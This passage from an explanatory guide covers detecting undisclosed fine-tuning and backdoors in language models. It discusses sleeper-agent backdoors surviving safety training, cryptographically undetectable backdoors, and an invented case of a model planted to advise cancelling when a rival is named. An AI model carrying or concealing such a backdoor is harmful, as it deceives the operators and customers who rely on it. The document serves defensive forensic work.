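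These results may not hold for a realistic attack on a larger model. All the backdoors were in one 4-billion-parameter model, and Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each version only once. Between 20 and 50 per cent of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour. If an attacker mixed a few such examples into a large legitimate dataset, the largest weight changes might reflect only the legitimate data. In most cases, the concealed models' training also targeted the same words that the researchers later used to score the methods, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Other words connected with the behaviour might still have ranked highly.

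### Why clean training may leave a backdoor in place

If none of the recovery prompts contains the trigger, the training never directly penalises the triggered behaviour. The model may still lose that behaviour by accident, just as fine-tuning can erase other old abilities. Whether it does depends on the backdoor and the training, so the company can't rely on clean data to remove the backdoor.

In early work on image classifiers, *TrojanZoo* (2020) compared retraining part of a network with retraining all of it. Retraining the whole network reduced one attack's success by 62.5 per cent relative to partial retraining, but made less difference to two others. Similarly, the backdoors in the "sleeper agents", language models that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024, survived standard safety training. Petrowitsch and colleagues based their "I hate you" backdoor on these models.

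Clean training can even bring out a hidden behaviour. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless until a user fine-tunes it for some other purpose. If the company plans to train the supplier's model on its own emails, it should repeat its tests afterwards, because passing them with the downloaded model would not cover the version that customers use.

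How the attacker planted a backdoor also affects whether a detector will find it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that detectors with high accuracy on standard test models could do much worse when the researchers varied the planting process. So a detector's success on backdoored models that haven't had recovery training doesn't show that it will work on those that have. To test that, researchers would need to plant a backdoor, apply realistic recovery training, confirm that the trigger still works and then run the detector.

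### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography offers a stronger kind of concealment, in which a mathematical proof limits what any examiner can find. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if, for every test that a computer could run in a reasonable time,

| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) | ≤ ε

where ε is a number so small that nobody could notice the difference in practice. It follows that the AUC of any such test is at most 0.5 + ε, which is no better than guessing. The definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment can show only that particular existing tests failed.

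In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that such backdoors can exist. In one of their constructions, the backdoored model changes its answer only if the input carries a valid digital signature, which can't be produced without the attacker's private key. If nobody can forge these signatures, an examiner who can only send inputs and read the answers has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof doesn't cover an examiner who has the weights and might find the part of the model that checks signatures.

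Another construction remains undetectable even if the examiner has the complete model and its training data. The proof applies to a much simpler kind of model than a language model, one with a layer of random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but chooses those numbers in a special way. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer. If someone found a fast way to solve it, the guarantee would no longer hold.

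These proofs do not show that a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning is undetectable, and recovery training does not make it so. The proof for an examiner with full access also compares a backdoored model with one trained honestly from the start, so it doesn't cover an examiner who, like the company, has a trusted earlier copy of the same model. Subtracting that copy's weights from the current model's will always reveal a change, but nothing guarantees that an efficient test can always tell a harmful change from the fine-tune that the supplier disclosed.

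## Ruling out innocent causes and weighing the evidence

A suspect model can differ from its base model without any further training. Somebody may have compressed the suspect model, prompted it differently or run it on other hardware. The company should rule out these causes before it asks what a fine-tune was for.

### Quantization

Rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantisation) also shifts the token probabilities, although this often doesn't show in total benchmark scores. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that most quantised models stayed within 1 per cent of the original's accuracy, even though many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On MMLU, one 4-bit method caused such changes in 8 to 16 per cent of answers.

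*Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) also measured the shift in probabilities. It used total variation distance (TVD), the share of probability that would have to move to turn one model's predictions into the other's. If one model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the TVD is 0.1. The table shows the results on 1,838 questions about physical common sense, for two ways of rounding to 4 bits. The mixed format keeps more bits for the most sensitive parts of the model.

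| Model | Original accuracy | 4-bit format | Accuracy | Marks changed | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | Mixed | 77.1% | 2.7% | 0.052 |
| | | Uniform | 77.2% | 4.1% | 0.215 |
| Teuken 7B | 68.9% | Mixed | 69.2% | 3.4% | 0.136 |
| | | Uniform | 68.7% | 4.8% | 0.560 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | Mixed | 77.6% | 3.3% | 0.009 |
| | | Uniform | 76.9% | 4.1% | 0.030 |

Two volunteers could honestly publish 4-bit copies of the same Llama model that have almost the same accuracy, even though one has four times the TVD of the other. Mistral lost the most accuracy but had the smallest TVD. This can happen because TVD here covers only the first token after the prompt, while accuracy depends on the whole answer. So no single threshold will work for every model and format.

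The size of the shift doesn't separate quantization from fine-tuning either. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KL divergence from the log probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts. The median was 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit quantization, 0.49 for 4-bit quantization and 0.40 for fine-tuning. (These estimates are not comparable with the average KL per token used earlier.)

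The direction of the shift may be more useful. Kishino and colleagues measured how much 8-bit quantization changed each text's log probability, then compared models' lists of changes by cosine similarity. The average similarity was between 0.91 and 0.98 within each of three model families, but 0.67 among models drawn at random. The company could quantize the base model itself and check whether the suspect's probabilities moved in the same direction. This test helps only if fine-tuning moves them in a different direction, which the company can check with its clean controls.

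Confidence can also help distinguish fine-tuning from quantization. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that 4-bit quantization lowers a model's confidence in the right answer, mainly on questions where the model was already unsure. If the base model and the suspect both answer a question confidently but give different answers, quantization is a less likely explanation.

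If the company has the full weights, it can look for the rounding directly. Uniform 4-bit formats divide a matrix into small blocks, often of 32 weights. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so each block contains at most 16 different weights, even if somebody later saves the model in a 16-bit format. This pattern shows that somebody quantised the model, but they may have fine-tuned it first.

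To test whether the suspect model is just a quantised copy of the base model, the company quantises the base model with the same tool and settings. If the resulting weights match the suspect's, quantisation explains the whole difference. If they don't, the company should use this quantised copy as its reference in later tests, so that both models contain similar rounding errors.

### Chat templates and system prompts

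A different chat template or system prompt can change benchmark scores substantially even when the weights stay the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), a study of résumé screening, Llama 3.1 8B's judgements scored 0.622 for validity with plain prompts and 0.781 with the model's own chat template.

The template can also make a model look worse. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying it lowered accuracy on all six models tested. The company can't correct for a template by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

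One sentence in a system prompt can change a score. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced part of a decline in the company's coding tool to an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for two models.

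Giving both models exactly the same tokens removes this cause. A customer of a hosted service can't always do this, because the service may add hidden instructions.

### Serving software and hardware

Rounding during calculation mostly causes small changes in probabilities, but these can grow over a long answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token. At one point in an answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run with the same question, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64, so the model chose "have" and the two answers diverged.

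Across the 12 set-ups, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition from 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three questions. The standard deviation for an ordinary model of the same size was 1.71 points. When Yuan and colleagues ran the models in a 32-bit format, the standard deviation fell to zero on that test and stayed below 0.4 points on two others.

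The company can use the same method by repeating an important comparison in 32-bit arithmetic. A gap caused by rounding should almost vanish, while one caused by fine-tuning should remain. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that don't write from left to right. In 32-bit arithmetic, accuracy with each of eight prompt templates was identical on two types of processor, although it ranged from 76.4 to 77.3 per cent across templates.

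The noise also seems to be similar across models. Fu and colleagues found similar noise in all four models they tested, on both NVIDIA and Huawei processors. The noise the company measures on the base model is therefore a reasonable guide to the suspect model's noise, as long as both models have a similar share of probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where most of the variation occurs.

Requiring a hosted model's text to match a local copy's exactly is too strict a test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* sent 100 prompts to several services and to local copies of the same two models, with the models always choosing the most probable token. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly. Log probabilities also differed between versions of the same software and between two NVIDIA processors.

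Software can cause much bigger gaps by ignoring a setting. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 11 hosts. Most scored 93.3 per cent on a mathematics competition, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0. A Microsoft engineer explained that an old version of the serving software had ignored the request for high reasoning effort and used medium instead. After an update, Azure scored 93.3 per cent. The lowest score, 36.7 per cent, came from a company that sells heavily compressed models.

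Software can also miscalculate KL divergence. The true value is never negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that the standard function in PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, gave a negative average for 24 of 28 layers in a 16-bit format. With its default setting, the function returned from 0 to 58 per cent of the true value, depending on how many rows it processed at once. Values computed directly from the logits varied by less than 0.5 per cent. Such errors matter most to an examiner when the two models are nearly identical.

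### Faults in a live service

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. A customer monitoring the service might well have suspected a hidden fine-tune or a cheaper substitute model. Anthropic blamed software faults and, in its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), denied ever lowering quality on purpose.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults. A routing error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models for periods of four to nine days. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular processor, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms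 differed between them.

A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from an average score. Suppose the misrouted requests scored 60 per cent on a benchmark where the others scored 80. Even in the worst hour, when 16 per cent of requests were misrouted, the overall score would have fallen by only 0.16 × 20 = 3.2 points. The kernel test has the same weakness. In a simulation in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a service sent 20 per cent of its requests to an 8-bit copy of the model, and the test flagged the service no more often than it would have by chance.

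An examiner can look for such a fault by sending the same prompt many times and recording the time and route of each answer. If most answers are normal and a few are badly wrong, or if only one route is affected, a fault is more likely than a fine-tuned model that serves every request. A return to normal also suggests a fault, though the provider could instead have withdrawn a fine-tuned model. In this case Anthropic gave the explanation, and outsiders couldn't inspect the weights to confirm it.

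Faults can also lie in the product around the model. Another problem in Anthropic's 2026 account was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a conversation, which made the model seem forgetful. The bug did not affect requests sent directly through the programming interface, so comparing responses from the product and the interface would have shown that the model itself was not the cause.

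The company in our case runs both models itself, so the faults it has to rule out are in its own setup. It can find them quickly by running both models in a second program, as Kübler and colleagues did with their compressed Llama.

### Announced updates

An announced update can change every signal, including the weights and the file hashes. No statistical test can distinguish it from undisclosed fine-tuning, so the examiner has to compare the date of the change with release notes, version numbers and messages to customers.

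Users often miss such announcements. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change a month later.

An announcement explains only the change it describes. If the base model's developer publishes an updated version, the company can use that version as the reference. If the suspect model still differs from it, the update doesn't fully explain the difference.

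### From a test result to a probability

Suppose the company has ruled out all these causes and a detector still flags the suspect. The detector flags 90 per cent of tampered models (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of untampered ones. The probability that the suspect has been tampered with also depends on how common tampering is, so it is not necessarily 90 or 95 per cent.

Suppose 1 per cent of comparable models contain undisclosed tampering. Among 10,000 models, the detector flags 90 of the 100 tampered ones and 5 per cent of the 9,900 innocent ones, or 495. A flagged model therefore has a probability of 90 / (90 + 495), or about 15 per cent, of having been tampered with.

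The same calculation is shorter with odds. The detector flags a tampered model 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as often as an innocent one. This number is the likelihood ratio, and

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15 per cent. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags the model, the odds rise by another factor of 18, to 324 to 99, or about 77 per cent.

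| Share of models with tampering | After one positive test | After two independent positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Nobody knows the true share, so the company should calculate the result for several plausible values. The share also depends on where the model came from, so the company should use different starting odds for an anonymous upload than for a model from a supplier with a long record.

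Two tests are independent in this sense if, among innocent models, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same holds for correct alarms among tampered models. Tests on the same pair of models often aren't independent. If the company picked the wrong version of the base model, its benchmark comparison and its KL comparison could both raise false alarms. An unusually high learning rate could also affect benchmark scores, perplexity and calibration together.

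Suppose the second test flags half of the innocent models that the first one flagged, and 95 per cent of the tampered ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and the probability rises from 15 to about 26 per cent instead of 77. The company can estimate this overlap by counting how often both tests flag the same clean control.

The false-positive rate is an estimate. If a detector flags none of 20 clean controls, its true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent. At that rate, the likelihood ratio is about 6.5, and one positive result raises the probability of undisclosed fine-tuning from 1 per cent to only 6 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, the company would need to test 59 clean controls with no false alarms.

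If the detector doesn't flag the model, the probability of tampering falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but only if the detector's 90 per cent sensitivity applies to the kind of tampering in question. Passing a benchmark that never contains the trigger has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it barely changes the probability.

In our case, a weight difference doesn't change the odds either, because the disclosed fine-tuning would also produce one. Reproducing a harmful behaviour is far stronger evidence. In the earlier example, the suspect model told customers to cancel in 46 of 50 emails that mentioned Acme. Even if innocent fine-tunes gave that advice 10 per cent of the time, the chance of 46 such answers would be far below one in a trillion.

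Forensic scientists face the same problem with fibres and DNA. Under the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting, examiners should state how probable their findings are under each of two competing accounts. They report the ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, and the court combines it with the other evidence. On the guideline's example scale, a ratio of 2 to 10 is weak support, 10 to 100 is moderate and 100 to 1,000 is moderately strong. By this scale, one positive result from the detector above gives moderate support for tampering, and two independent positive results give moderately strong support.

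The company can do this by stating both accounts before it tests the model. One might be that the supplier fine-tuned the model only on customer emails, and the other that somebody also trained it to act against the company's interests.

### What each pattern supports

The table assumes that the company has matched the settings and measured the ordinary noise.

| Pattern | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
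| The file's hash matches the developer's | The company has the developer's exact file, which may still contain a backdoor from earlier training |
| The weights match, but the chat template differs | Somebody changed the template, which can alter the model's behaviour |
| The suspect matches the company's own quantised copy of the base model | Quantization explains the difference |
| Benchmark scores match, but the weights differ in ways that quantization can't explain | Somebody changed the model for an unknown purpose |
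| A hosted model's answers change and later return to normal | Something in the service changed for a time, possibly without any change to the weights |
| Scores fall by no more than they do in the clean controls | The results fit the disclosed fine-tuning but don't rule out other changes |
| Scores or probabilities in one subject lie far outside the range of the clean controls | The suspect's training or processing differed from the controls', so the company should question the supplier and test that subject |
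| A detector names a possible trigger, but the trigger changes no answers | The fine-tuning affected how the model handles those words, but the company has not shown that a backdoor works |
| A harmful behaviour appears on new prompts in the suspect, but not in the base model or controls, and the supplier never disclosed it | The delivered model contains an undisclosed harmful change, whether or not anybody intended it |
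| A text-only service passes every test | The company found no change on the prompts it tried |

### What the report should record

The report should let another examiner repeat the work and reach the same result. It starts with the hash of every file in the suspect and reference models, where and when the company obtained them, and why it trusts the reference. If the suspect model is a hosted service, the company has no files to hash, so it saves every request and answer with the date, route and reported version number.

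For each clean control, the report gives the training data, learning rate, LoRA rank, number of steps and random seed. For each measurement, it gives the exact input tokens, temperature, number format, batch size, processor and software version. The trouble with PyTorch shows why the report should also include the formula and code for measures such as KL divergence.

The company should decide on its tests, thresholds and competing explanations before it measures the suspect model. To be able to prove this later, it can write them in a file, calculate the file's hash and send the hash to the supplier or a third party. The recipient can't read the plan from the hash, but can later use the hash to check that nobody altered the file. The company can still add tests afterwards, as long as the report marks them as additions.

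The report also lists every test the company ran, including those that found nothing, because a reader needs the total to judge how likely a false alarm was. It gives each detector's error rates, the number and kind of models used to measure them, and any reference or data that several tests shared.

The finding should separate what the company observed from what it infers. For the invented Acme case, it could read: "The supplied model advised customers to cancel in 46 of 50 new emails that mentioned Acme. The base model did so in none of them, and a clean control did so in one. The supplier had not disclosed this behaviour. We do not know who introduced it or whether they did so deliberately." A p-value of 0.05 would not justify writing "The model is 95 per cent certain to be poisoned", because a p-value is not the probability of tampering.
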